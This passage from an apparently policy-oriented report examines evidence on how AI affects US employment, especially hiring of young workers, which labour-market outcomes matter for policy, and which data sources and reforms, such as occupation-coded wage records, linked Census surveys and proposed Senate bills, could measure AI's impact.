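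Raymond and Dillon found that monthly hiring at firms that never adopted Copilot fell from 2.7% to 1.8% of the workforce between January 2022 and December 2024. They estimate that wider contractions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. Copilot therefore added to a slump that would have happened anyway.

### Call centres

Employment among young workers has fallen in customer support as well as programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find the decline in customer support in the ADP records. Humlum and Vestergaard also find it in Denmark, but they find that the employers that adopted chatbots did not cause it.

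If AI were reducing total call-centre employment, that would mean lower costs had not brought in enough extra calls to keep everyone employed. In the earlier support-firm example, the price elasticity of demand would be below 1. But a fall in call-centre employment in one country can't by itself establish that AI is responsible, since the companies that use call centres may also have cut costs or moved the work for other reasons.

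In the Philippines, one of the largest centres for outsourced call-centre work, the industry association has reported growing employment since ChatGPT appeared. But the association has an interest in presenting a healthy industry, and its figures include other outsourced office work. Philippine employment could also grow while the global total shrank, if companies in rich countries sent more of their remaining work abroad.

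### What would settle the question

Researchers largely agree that young workers in American jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind other young workers since 2022, and that AI has not caused widespread job losses. The evidence that AI coding tools cut junior hiring at large firms is also strong. It is much less certain how far this effect extends to other occupations, and how much of the 19% shortfall is due to AI. The evidence so far does not justify attributing the whole shortfall to AI or ruling AI out as a cause.

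More payroll data of the same kind won't resolve this, because AI exposure will still be correlated with remote work and education. Repeating the contract-review study with AI products for customer service, law, accounting and marketing is more promising. Raymond and Dillon point out that many software companies sell new AI tools through existing contracts, so the method should work for many occupations besides programming. If firms with early reviews cut junior hiring in most of these occupations, AI would explain much more of the decline than the Danish results suggest. If only programmers were affected, remote work and the general slump would better explain the decline in other occupations.

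Researchers would also need to follow the young people these firms didn't hire. If total employment among young people fell in the places and occupations where firms happened to adopt AI early, AI would have reduced employment. If those young people found other jobs just as quickly, AI would mainly have changed where they work and perhaps what they earn.

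## Which outcomes matter for policy

Even if researchers agreed on how many jobs AI had removed, governments would still have to decide which harms to look for. The unemployment rate, where most people start, can fall while employers are cutting jobs. In November 2026 American employers cut 6,000 jobs, when forecasters had expected them to add about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1% to 4.0%. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to people leaving the labour force, which shrank by about 178,000.

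### How unemployment can fall when jobs do

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), the official monthly report, generally counts people as unemployed only if they have no work, are available for it and have looked for it in the past four weeks. The labour force is everyone who is either employed or unemployed, so:

unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ (employed + unemployed)

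Suppose a town has a labour force of 1,000 and ten people lose their jobs to AI. The effect on the rate depends on what they and other jobseekers do next:

| | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 950 | 50 | 5.0% |
| All ten look for work | 940 | 60 | 6.0% |
| All ten stop working for good | 940 | 50 | 5.1% |
| All ten stop, and ten other jobseekers give up | 940 | 40 | 4.1% |

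November looked most like the last row. The published figures imply that the number of unemployed people fell by about 200,000, while the number with jobs, as households reported it, rose by only about 20,000. (The loss of 6,000 jobs comes from a separate survey of employers.)

However, one month of data is weak evidence. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a monthly change in employment must reach about 122,000 in the employer survey, or 650,000 in the household survey, to be statistically significant. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, Berger (2026) also disputes the widely repeated claim, which Rainey includes, that the labour force shrank by a million over the year. Each January the bureau adopts new population estimates without revising earlier months, so the claim compares figures based on different estimates. In an experimental series that corrects for this, the labour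 force grew by 337,000.

The unemployment rate also leaves out many people who want more work. In October, 4.8 million Americans worked part time because they couldn't get full-time hours, and another 1.6 million wanted a job and had looked for one in the past year but not in the past month. Counting both groups with the unemployed raises the rate from 4.1% to about 7.9%.

Job growth is also hard to interpret, because the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment from rising depends on immigration. Growth averaged 47,000 jobs a month from September to November. Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026) quotes the economist Dean Baker, who says this is enough when there is almost no net immigration. If a government had decided, when immigration was high, to act whenever growth fell below, for example, 50,000 jobs a month, it would now be responding to a change in population.

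### The first job

Hiring of first-time job seekers is probably the most useful outcome to watch, because it can change before anyone is laid off. The 19% employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations opened mostly through reduced hiring.

Unemployment figures include some of these people. In October, 778,000 of the 7.1 million unemployed were looking for their first job. But that number rose by 116,000 in September and fell by 40,000 in October. It also excludes graduates who wait tables or stay in college because no office will hire them as beginners. The number of hires by age and occupation would be a better measure.

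Starting a career when unemployment is high can reduce pay for years. *The Short- and Long-Term Career Effects of Graduating in a Recession* (Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Heisz, 2012) linked the university and earnings records of Canadian men who graduated between 1976 and 1995. It compared men who graduated when unemployment was high with those who graduated when it was low. A recession that raised unemployment by five percentage points cut graduates' initial earnings by about 9%. The loss halved within five years and disappeared after about ten. If the loss shrank steadily, it would total almost half a year's pay.

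These graduates started at lower-paying employers and caught up by moving to better ones, although the least advantaged often did not. Employers start hiring again when a recession ends. If AI permanently removes junior work, however, graduates may have fewer good jobs to move into, and the Canadian figures would understate the harm. The figures would overstate it if new kinds of junior jobs appeared quickly.

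### Earnings after a job loss

Losing an established job usually costs more. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers*, Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1992) used the quarterly earnings of a 5% sample of Pennsylvania's workers from 1974 to 1986. They compared people who had been with the same employer since at least 1974 and left between 1980 and 1986 with similar workers who kept their jobs. To exclude most people who quit or were fired for poor work, they looked separately at firms whose employment had fallen more than 30% below its late-1970s peak.

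Six years after leaving these shrinking firms, workers earned $1,500 a quarter less than they would have otherwise, a loss equal to 25% of their former pay. Their earnings recovered little after the third year. Changing industry explained only part of the loss, because manufacturing workers who found a new job in the same narrow industry were still 20% below their expected earnings, compared with 38% for those who left manufacturing.

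Workers' earnings began to fall about three years before they left their jobs, and were already $1,000 a quarter below their expected level just before they left. Measuring the loss against the final year's pay would therefore have captured only about half of it. Similarly, a programme that replaces part of a worker's most recent wage would not cover the earnings lost while the firm was declining.

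The recession of the early 1980s hit Pennsylvania hard, but Jacobson and colleagues estimate that earnings losses would have been only 30% smaller if the whole state had had a labour market as strong as Philadelphia's. A later study of Connecticut, *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers Revisited* by Couch and Placzek (2010), found smaller losses of more than 30% at first and up to 15% after six years. It attributes the difference to the unusually large share of Pennsylvania's displaced workers who received unemployment insurance, since the losses were concentrated among recipients. A range of 15–25% seems fair for the lasting losses of long-serving workers in mass layoffs, but not for everyone who loses a job. In Pennsylvania, people who left healthier firms recovered within three to five years.

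The state of the economy makes a large difference to how much workers lose after a layoff. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) uses Social Security records from 1974 to 2008 to add up the earnings men lost over the 20 years after a mass layoff. It discounts later losses by 5% a year, so a dollar lost in the tenth year counts as about 61 cents.

| National unemployment at the time of the layoff | Average loss, in years of former earnings | Equivalent pay cut in every one of the 20 years |
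|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 1.4 | About 11% |
| Above 8% | 2.8 | About 22% |

For a man who earned $50,000, that is a loss of $70,000 in good times and $140,000 in bad times. The same number of AI layoffs could therefore do about twice as much harm in a slump, which is a good reason to make support more generous when unemployment is high. But even the smaller loss is far more than a few months of unemployment benefits would replace.

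Long-run earnings are the best measure of how much harm a job loss does, but the data arrive much too late to trigger a programme. Governments can use past studies of long-run earnings to decide how much help to offer, and faster measures to decide when to offer it.

### Time out of work, pay and hours

How long people spend out of work shows who is using up their savings. The official count of long-term unemployed people lags job losses because it includes only those who have been out of work for at least 27 weeks. Someone who loses a job on 1 January can't be counted until July.

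The duration of unemployment can also mislead. The median unemployed American had been looking for work for 12.2 weeks in November, the longest in five years, and 28.0% of the unemployed had been looking for at least 27 weeks. Berger shows that these figures were high partly because short-term unemployment had fallen. Suppose ten people are unemployed, four of them long-term. If three of the other six find jobs, the long-term share rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody's search has become harder. Over the past year, unemployment fell almost entirely among people who had been looking for 14 weeks or less, but those who had been looking longer did not share in the improvement. The number of long-term unemployed people is a better measure than their share, and the proportion of newly displaced people who are back at work after six months would be better than either.

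Pay can fall without anyone losing a job. According to Rainey, average hourly earnings rose 3% in the year to November while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. Those figures don't link the fall to AI. Averages can also hide harm. Suppose a firm has 80 experienced agents on $25 an hour and 20 beginners on $18. Average pay is $23.60. If the firm stops employing beginners, average pay rises by 6%, though nobody has had a raise. Tracking the same people's pay over time avoids this problem.

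Hours can fall before employment does because an employer can cut shifts before it cuts staff. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) puts the average workweek at 34.4 hours and average pay at $38.10 an hour. Losing one hour from that week would cut a worker's weekly pay by 2.9% without changing the job count. In Pennsylvania, temporary layoffs became more common in the two years before workers left for good, so falling worker earnings at a firm could serve as a warning.

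### Participation

Participation, the share of people aged 16 and over who are in the labour force, was 61.8% in November. A fall can show that people have given up looking for work, and the unemployment rate does not count them. But people also leave to retire, study or care for relatives, and an ageing population lowers participation even in a healthy job market.

The share of people in their main working years who have a job is more useful, since few people that age are students or retired. Berger puts it at 80.70% in November, unchanged from October. That weakens the most pessimistic explanation for the month's fall in unemployment, which is that discouraged workers stopped looking for jobs. If AI were permanently pushing many people in their thirties and forties out of work, this share should fall, though probably only after hiring and hours had fallen.

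### Job quality and monitoring

AI can make a job worse without removing it. *We Need Better Data on Workplace AI* (Owen Davis, 2024) draws attention to employers' use of AI in management. Employers can buy software that screens applicants, sets pay offers, times tasks and infers a call-centre worker's mood. In a survey from late 2023, 30% of American workers worried that AI could eliminate their position, while 71% were concerned about its use in hiring and promotion.

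AI could harm workers by lowering their pay, even if employment and output don't change. If an applicant would accept $22 an hour but the firm doesn't know it, the firm might offer $25. Software that predicts the lowest offer the applicant would accept could let the firm pay $22 instead. Davis finds effects of this kind in theoretical models but says researchers have not yet tested them quantitatively.

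Digital monitoring is already common. Davis cites a survey by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez in which more than two-thirds of American workers reported some form of it, and nearly 40% said that algorithms assigned their tasks or schedules. Workers under more intense monitoring were less satisfied and had lower well-being. The survey doesn't show that monitoring caused this, or that the tools used AI. In a 2024 survey of human resources staff, 26% used some form of AI, and a tenth of those (under 3% of the total) said their firms had AI monitoring. These figures are two years old and probably too low now.

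Job quality could change very early, since a firm can install monitoring software long before it can automate a job. But there is no monthly figure for job quality, and it is hard to know how much a given amount of monitoring matters, because a timer that helps a supervisor plan breaks and one that triggers dismissals would both count.

### Who can recover, and where they live

Two people who lose the same income may not suffer equally. Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to find new work and limit the damage after losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, estimated it for 356 occupations that cover 95.9% of American workers. They combined four things:

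- **Savings:** what a typical worker could spend quickly, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debts.
- **Transferable skills:** how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.
- **Local jobs:** how densely employment is packed into the areas where people in the occupation work.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which counts against the occupation.

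They ranked occupations by measuring how far each one is from the average on each of the four factors and taking the mean. Research on displaced workers supports including all four factors, but not weighting them equally. In one study they cite, Farber found that displaced workers aged 55–64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be re-employed than those aged 35–44. In another, Neffke and colleagues found that people who moved to jobs that demanded more skill caught up within seven years, while those who moved to less skilled jobs never did.

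Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity, such as marketing managers and web designers. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of those studied, are in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt. About five million of them are general office clerks, secretaries or medical secretaries. Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Davis and von Wachter's estimates of long-run losses cover only men, so they may be a poor guide to what a displaced secretary would lose.

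The 6.1 million figure counts workers in occupations where losing a job would probably be hard on the worker, not workers who are expected to lose their jobs. The calculation assigns every secretary a typical secretary's savings. It also largely misses the harm that current data suggest most strongly, which is reduced hiring of beginners. The index treats older age, but not youth, as a disadvantage, so an occupation full of young people scores well even if nobody is hiring beginners. Manning and Aguirre acknowledge that small losses early in a career can compound, and they tested versions that included the share of workers under 25. A government that used the main index to direct all its help would reach older clerks who are laid off, but it could miss graduates who never get hired.

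The 6.1 million workers are also spread widely. Across 927 urban areas, their share of the workforce ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and in nine out of ten areas it is between 3.1% and 5.2%. The highest shares are in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks. In San Jose, in Silicon Valley, the share is only 2.9%.

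Factory closures did much of their damage in particular towns, so aid to those towns could reach many of the people affected, but aid to the hardest-hit places would miss most of the vulnerable clerical workers. Regional figures are still worth tracking because displaced workers lose more income when layoffs are clustered. Jacobson and colleagues found that workers displaced in the Pittsburgh region lost $700 a quarter more in the long run than those in the Philadelphia region, even after accounting for their former industry. However, regional figures show a slump only after many people have lost work.

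### The labour share

The labour share can show that income is moving from workers as a group to owners of capital, even if everyone still has a job. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income. If AI raises national income by 10% and total pay by 2%, the labour share falls to about 56%. Workers as a group are slightly better off, but owners have received most of the gain.

A falling labour share doesn't show that anyone needs help this month. It also doesn't show who lost, since a pay rise for engineers could offset a pay cut for clerks in the total. It matters more for longer-term decisions, such as whether to tax capital more or give everyone a stake in it. A large and lasting fall would also make some of the other evidence less reliable. Manning and Aguirre warn that past patterns of recovery may not hold if AI changes labour's share of income or makes whole sets of skills redundant.

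### Jobs, incomes or the quality of work

People who disagree about how the labour market is doing are often looking at different outcomes. Rainey quotes the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the November report "awesomely strong" because most people who want work already have it. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring and pay had fallen behind prices. Owen Davis would want to know how employers were treating the people who had jobs.

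The choice affects who gets help. Three changes at the customer-support firm from the earlier examples would look very different:

| What happens | Number of jobs | Incomes of people already working | Quality of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm stops hiring beginners | Falls | No change | May not change |
| A displaced agent takes a job at 70% of the old wage | No change | Fall | May improve or worsen |
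| Software starts scoring every call | No change | May not change | Probably worsens |

Job counts come out quickly and cover almost the whole economy. The November figures, for example, came out on 4 December. But early counts are rough. The official estimate of September's job growth went from 29,000 to 60,000 and then to 3,000. Job counts would also fail to show the displaced agent in the second row.

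Tracking incomes would show that agent's loss, as well as the losses of anyone whose hours had been cut. It would miss the beginners, who have no earlier income to compare with, and anyone living on generous benefits who badly wanted to work. Tracking job quality would show the effects of the call-scoring software, but would be little help to a government deciding how much to pay anyone.

These measures suit different decisions. Hiring of young people is the best early warning, and job quality is the right test for rules on workplace monitoring. Broad employment figures detect a general slump well, so they are suitable for extending benefits automatically. The earnings of the same people over several years are the best guide to who needs financial support and how much, because they would reflect a lost job, shorter hours or a lower-paid new job. Governments would need a separate count of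 people who have never had a job.

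## What data should be collected

To connect any of these outcomes to AI, a government needs to know which employers and workers use AI, what they use it for, what happens to those workers, and what would have happened to them without AI. At the customer-support firm, it would need to know that the firm bought software to write call notes, that it then hired 10 agents in a year instead of the usual 30, and how many agents similar firms hired without the software.

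American statistics rarely combine even the first two. The American Economic Association's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises a meeting of 40 economists and other experts, gives one reason. Household surveys collect people's occupations but little information about their employers, while business surveys collect information about employers but generally don't ask about occupations.

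### What American sources cover

*Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, which Goldschlag wrote for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, reviews the main data sources. The table combines his account with details from the National Academies and from the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026).

| Source | Sample | Delay | Occupation detail | Questions about AI |
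|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual Business Survey (ABS) | 300,000–850,000 firms | About two years | None | In some years |
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | 1.2 million firms, of which 10–15% reply | Less than a month | None | Every two weeks, plus occasional longer sets |
| Current Population Survey (CPS) | About 60,000 households a month | A few weeks | Yes, but few people in each occupation | None |
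| Occupational Employment and Wage Statistics (OEWS) | About 1.1 million workplaces over three years | Until the following spring | Detailed, by industry and place | None |
| Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS) | 7,000–8,000 replies a month | About five weeks | None | None |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Nearly all employers | About nine months | None | None |
| Private payroll records (ADP) | More than 25 million employees | Days | Job titles | None |
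| Online job advertisements (Lightcast) | 51,000 job boards and company websites | Up to two weeks | Job titles, tasks and skills | None, but advertisements mention AI skills |

No official source in the table has both occupations and AI use, which is why researchers fall back on exposure scores.

Private data come out sooner than official data. Revelio Labs' *Revelio Public Labor Statistics Reports US Economy Adds 38k Jobs in November* (2026) came out on 3 December, a day before the official report of a loss of 6,000 jobs. Although one shows a gain and the other a loss, the difference of 44,000 is well within the official survey's margin of error.

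Private data can also cover some employers better than official surveys do. The National Academies cite a study by Cajner and colleagues, who found that ADP's records represented small firms better than the government's monthly survey of employers did. But job advertisements and online résumés over-represent large, digitised businesses and skilled jobs, and a company can stop publishing its figures whenever doing so is no longer profitable. Official statistics are more likely to be available in ten years, with the same definitions.

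### Why estimates of AI use disagree

Estimates of the share of American firms that used AI in 2025 run from 9% to 78%. Goldschlag collects the main ones:

| What counts as using AI | Share of firms in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Using AI to produce goods or services (BTOS, old question) | About 9% on average |
| Using AI in any business function (BTOS, new question) | 17% in November |
| Paying for an AI subscription (customers of Ramp, an expense-management company) | 26% in January, about 39% a few months later |
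| Using large language models to generate text (survey of senior executives) | 54% |
| Using any AI-related technology, including robots and autonomous vehicles (same survey) | 78% |

The last two rows come from the same survey, so the definition alone accounts for a difference of 24 percentage points. Adoption rates also depend on which firms are counted. Ramp's customers are not typical businesses, and big companies adopt AI far more often than small ones. In 2021, according to the American Economic Association, 4.8% of all American businesses used AI, compared with 44.2% of those with at least 25,000 employees.

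The BTOS figure for AI use jumped from 10% to 17% when the Census Bureau changed one phrase. Until autumn 2025, the survey asked whether a business used AI "in the production of goods and services". In November it began asking about "any business function". A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements would have answered no in September and yes in November. Anyone who read the two figures as one series would conclude that AI use had risen by 70% in two months. From November to February, with the wording unchanged, the figure rose by one percentage point. An agency can avoid such a break by putting both versions of a question to similar groups of firms for a few survey rounds.

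Low response rates add another uncertainty. Suppose 10% of firms use AI, and 15% of them reply to a survey, compared with 10% of other firms. Of every 1,000 firms, 15 users and 90 non-users reply, so the survey's estimate of AI use is 14%. The Census Bureau can adjust for differences in size and industry between firms that reply and firms that don't, but it can't directly observe whether the firms that don't reply use AI.

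A yes-or-no question about AI use also reveals little about jobs. In the longer set of BTOS questions from late 2025 and early 2026, 44% of AI-using firms said AI assisted their workers, 11% said it had created tasks, and 10% said it had replaced tasks. For employment policy, the firms to follow are those that use AI to replace tasks. If 18% of firms use AI, these are only about 1.8% of all firms (0.18 × 0.10), and most of them said it had replaced just a small number of tasks.

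### Why small samples miss young workers

The Current Population Survey is timely and records people's occupations, but it reaches too few people in any one of them. Suppose it finds 100 programmers aged 22 to 25 this year. By chance alone, the number of such people in a random sample varies by roughly its square root, which is 10. To compare two years, we have to allow for chance in both. If the two samples are independent, the 95% margin of error on the change is:

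1.96 × √(100 + 100) = 27.7 workers, or about 28%

The survey could therefore find 100 young programmers one year and 80 the next even if their actual number had not changed. A real fall of 20% would also be hard to establish, and the gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in ADP's payroll records is smaller than 20%.

The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Detecting a 10% change would take about 770 young programmers in each year, and a 5% change about 3,100. The real survey's margin differs somewhat from this calculation, but not by enough to make 100 workers sufficient. Its repeat interviews with the same households make changes easier to detect, while its interviews with neighbours, who tend to resemble one another, make them harder to detect.

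### Occupations in wage records

Adding occupations to wage records would probably do more good than any other proposal. The Census Bureau builds the Quarterly Workforce Indicators from the wage records that employers file with their state for unemployment insurance, but most states don't ask for each worker's occupation, hours or place of work. If they did, the indicators could show the number of young programmers hired in each state and how their pay changed, with no sampling error. Data on hours would also distinguish a cut in hourly pay from a shorter work week.

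Washington State already requires employers to report occupation codes. The Foundation for American Innovation suggests three ways to extend this to other states: a federal requirement, federal money for states' reporting systems, or a model law with common technical standards. The standards matter most if states act separately, because data based on 50 different lists of occupations would be hard to combine. A House committee's draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Labor Department write the standards.

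Much of the burden would fall on employers, who would have to match their own job titles to official codes. But a firm with 100 agents in four kinds of job would match four titles rather than 100 people, and after that it would only need to match new titles. Language models could do much of the matching.

The alternative is to use the occupations that Americans already state on their income tax returns. Census Bureau and tax agency researchers have made good progress with this, according to Goldschlag, and employers would not have to report anything new. But people file only once a year and describe their work in their own words, so an entry like "consultant" could refer to many different jobs.

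Either way, one file would hold a person's employer, pay and occupation. A table published from it could expose the salary of the only radiologist in a rural county, even without a name. Agencies prevent this by withholding figures that cover only a few people or businesses, which makes the tables less detailed. They already withhold about 28% of BTOS's state-level figures.

The best objection is that an occupation code doesn't show which tasks a worker does. A call-center agent who used to answer calls and now checks an AI system's answers may keep the same code. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* raises a related problem, that standard data can miss jobs created by new technologies. Wage records also leave out the self-employed, including the new freelancers whom Palagashvili described to the Senate. Still, better wage records would be worth having even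 if AI turned out to matter little, because they would help identify people who have lost income for any reason.

The indicators also arrive about nine months late. The National Directory of New Hires, which the government uses to find parents who owe child support, is much faster. Employers must report each new hire to their state within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month. Goldschlag wants to combine the directory with the wage records. Congress would have to be comfortable with using a child support database for labour statistics as well, under rules that kept the statistics from being used against individuals.

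### Linking AI use to employment records

The Census Bureau surveys firms about whether they use AI, and it has records of who works for almost every firm. It could match the two to compare hiring, departures and pay at firms that use AI with those at other firms, instead of guessing from exposure scores.

Matching these records is cheap for a new source of data, because the bureau already holds both sets and has done similar matches. According to the National Academies, the bureau has linked the Annual Business Survey to records of firms' growth and productivity, and patents to records of inventors and their employers. The main expenses are staff, computing and supervised access for outside researchers. The bureau also needs each state's agreement, because the wage records belong to the states.

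Linking the records makes a leak more harmful, because one leak could expose both a company's AI plans and its employees' pay. Researchers therefore work with such files in secure federal data centres and take out only results that don't identify anyone.

Sample size limits what linking can show. BTOS surveys one panel of about 200,000 firms at a time. If 12.5% reply and 18% of those use AI, the panel yields 4,500 AI-using firms, an average of four to five for each combination of 50 states and 20 industries. Pooling all six panels raises that average to 27, which is still too few for reliable local figures. Linking is better suited to national questions, such as whether AI-using firms in finance hire fewer people under 25.

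A similar link could follow people who finish university and never get a first job. The Census Bureau already matches some universities' records to wage records and publishes graduates' earnings by degree and subject. Coverage depends on agreements with individual universities and varies greatly between states. With more agreements, the bureau could count how many of each year's graduates have no recorded wages a year later. Some of those graduates would be studying, self-employed or abroad, but a sharp rise in one subject would be an early warning, and unemployment figures might miss it.

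### Asking about AI every year

The linked records will be only as good as the survey questions about AI, and the Annual Business Survey has asked different questions in different years. Goldschlag wants it to ask the same core questions every year, along with others that change as needed. At a minimum, the core questions would cover whether a firm uses AI and how that use has affected its demand for workers and skills. Carol Rogers, director of the Indiana Business Research Center, told senators in July that the government first needs common definitions "so that we compare apples to apples", according to Roll Call.

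Data should also come from workers, because many use AI without their employer's involvement. The Foundation for American Innovation proposes adding three questions to the monthly household survey: whether people used generative AI for work in the past month, how often, and whether their employer provided it. The survey already records jobs, hours and earnings, so researchers could compare these directly between users and non-users. A longer annual set of questions would cover how much time AI saves and whether the worker's team has grown or shrunk.

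Extra questions are inexpensive and pose little privacy risk, since the agencies already protect the other answers. But longer forms can drive people away, and response rates are already falling. This is one reason to leave some surveys alone. Nine senators suggested asking JOLTS employers for the occupations and wages of everyone they hire or lose. Goldschlag and the foundation both think wage records would be a better source for this. Goldschlag would add a simpler question to JOLTS about whether the firm uses AI, so that hiring and layoffs could be compared almost at once, while the foundation would give the survey low priority.

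Respondents may also not know the answer. They may not notice AI built into accounting software, and the person who fills in a large company's form may not know what its engineers use. Questions about AI's effects will get harder to answer over time. A firm that has just installed a chatbot may know whether it led to fewer hires, but after five years and two reorganisations, it is unlikely to be able to tell. Agencies should therefore ask about effects now and later rely more on facts such as which tasks AI does and when the firm started using it.

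### Usage data from AI companies

AI companies can collect data that no survey can. They can classify millions of conversations by task and by whether the user wants the task done or wants help with it, and match the tasks to occupations. In its first such study, Anthropic found that software development and writing made up about half of Claude's use, but that people in 36% of occupations used it for at least a quarter of their tasks. OpenAI and Microsoft have published similar studies.

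AI companies each sort their data differently, so the results are hard to combine. One proposal is a common method for turning conversations into statistics about tasks. A more ambitious proposal is for AI companies to give the Census Bureau confidential lists of their business customers. The bureau could match these lists to its employment records and learn what happened at firms that bought a lot of AI, without relying on anyone's memory.

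The companies would do most of the work, and the privacy risks are greater than for the other proposals. Conversations can contain medical details, trade secrets and complaints about managers. Nobody outside the company needs to read them to produce the statistics, because the company can report totals by task. A customer list is less personal but commercially valuable.

A bigger weakness is that each company's data covers only its own customers. If total AI use doubles while one company's share falls from 40% to 30%, its own data will show growth of only 50%. A bank that runs a freely available model on its own computers may not appear in any AI company's data. AI companies also have a commercial interest in how the public sees their effect on jobs.

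Voluntary reporting by employers can bias the data. The American Economic Association warns that research will understate displacement if firms that cut jobs rarely share data. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, 30 of them cut their staff by 10%, and the other 70 cut nobody. The true average cut is 3%, but if all 70 share their data and only six of the 30 do, the average appears to be about 0.8%.

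Usage data are best for learning which tasks AI is taking over and how fast that is changing. They are poor for estimating how many firms use AI or how many jobs it has removed, unless the government can match them to records that cover everyone.

### Denmark's registers

Denmark already has much of the data system that American reformers want. Each resident has a personal number that appears in tax, employment, education and benefit records, so the statistics office can link them. Employers report pay and hours every month, and the records also include occupations. Approved researchers use the records on secure systems, with names and personal numbers removed.

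This is how Humlum and Vestergaard connected 25,000 workers' answers about chatbots to their actual pay and hours. They still needed a survey because the registers don't record who uses AI. Denmark also has only about three million workers, so even a complete count includes few young people in a given occupation. The same records for the United States would cover about 50 times as many people. But the United States has no single population register, and many Americans would object to creating one. Adding a few fields to existing state reports would provide a good part of the benefit without a register.

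### Why linked records don't prove cause

Suppose linked records show that employment fell by 6% in a year at firms that adopted AI and rose by 2% at other firms, a gap of eight percentage points. If annual employment growth at the adopters was already five points lower before they bought AI, only three points are left to explain. Even those three could have another cause, such as a new chief executive who closed a division in the same month as buying AI. Data on more firms, in more detail, would make the estimate of the gap more precise but would not show how much of it AI caused.

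Staggered adoption gives a better estimate of AI's effect on jobs. Suppose a bank installs an AI assistant in half of its branches this January and the other half next January, in an order set by the installers' travel schedule. Each half starts with 1,000 staff. By December the early branches have 940 and the waiting branches 980, so the estimated effect is a loss of 40 jobs. If the waiting branches shrink in the same way after they get the assistant, the estimate becomes more convincing.

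The order in which branches get the assistant has to be unrelated to staffing. If the bank started with branches it already planned to shrink, the comparison would fail. Waiting branches may also stop hiring in anticipation of the assistant, which would hide part of the effect. Once every branch has the assistant, no comparison group remains. Early adopters are a poor substitute because they may still be adjusting. Raymond and Dillon's study of programmers relied on a similar accident of timing, the dates of contract reviews.

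To use such accidents, researchers need to know when each firm or team began using AI. They can't get that date from a survey that covers only current use. Adding the question "When did you start?" would cost very little and make the linked records far more useful.

Randomly assigning access gives stronger evidence still, because chance decides who gets it. A government that wanted to help small firms adopt AI could give vouchers to 1,000 of 2,000 applicants by lottery. Suppose 60% of the winners use AI, as do 20% of the losers, who buy it without a voucher. After a year, the winners employ 2% fewer people than the losers. The lottery raised AI use by 40 percentage points, so the estimated effect on employment at firms whose decision depended on the voucher is a fall of 5% (2 ÷ 0.40). This assumes that the voucher affected employment only through the use of AI.

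Most experiments so far measure how well people work with AI, which is easier to study than employment. In one that the American Economic Association describes, Agarwal and colleagues compared radiologists reading X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions were more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but seeing them did not improve diagnoses on average because the radiologists didn't give them the right weight. That result is useful for training, but it doesn't show how many radiologists a hospital will employ in five years.

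Even a perfect experiment on firms would leave out much of the wider economy. If voucher winners take customers from the losers, the losers will shrink, and the comparison will make AI look better for jobs than it is. If people the winners don't hire find work at the losing firms, AI will look worse than it is. Researchers can partly solve this by randomising whole towns or industries, which takes many more firms. The occupation-coded wage records would also help, because they would follow people from one employer to the next.

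### The bills and the research hub

Two bills in Congress would carry out parts of this agenda. The broader one is the Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. Within a year, it would add or improve AI questions in five federal surveys, including ABS, BTOS and the monthly household survey. It would also have the Census Bureau publish a pilot series on how workers move between at least 15 occupations that AI may affect. The series could show, for example, whether former secretaries become office managers or shop assistants. The bill would let the bureau test wage records with occupation codes in a few states, but it wouldn't require states to collect them.

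The bill would require the government to keep companies' voluntarily submitted data confidential and use it only for statistics, not to enforce regulations or bring antitrust cases. These protections may persuade more companies to take part, but they don't ensure that the participants are representative of companies in general.

An unusual part of the bill would test the government's forecasts. The Labor Department would publish a range for employment in each of at least 15 occupations two, four and eight years ahead. Each range should normally have a 60% chance of containing the actual figure. The department would later have to score its forecasts against what happened. If about nine of 15 outcomes fell inside their ranges, it would have judged its uncertainty well, but if only four did, policymakers would know to trust its next forecasts less.

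The bill's main weakness is its funding. It authorises $53.5 million in total for 2026 to 2030, about $10.7 million a year. The largest item, $18 million, is for the forecasts. The bill authorises nothing extra for the survey questions, the series on job moves or the research hub, so the agencies would have to pay for some of the most valuable parts out of existing budgets. The Census Bureau could also drop the series on job moves if it published a report explaining why the work was impractical or too expensive.

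The U.S. Senate's *Workforce Transparency Act* (2026), which the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Ted Budd introduced on 30 April, focuses on data that AI developers and employers would report voluntarily. According to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Workforce Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), participants would report totals on which tasks people use AI for, where, and how this changes. They could also submit up to two years of past data, which would help researchers compare figures from before and after a change. But if companies began reporting in early 2027, the data would go back only to early 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT appeared.

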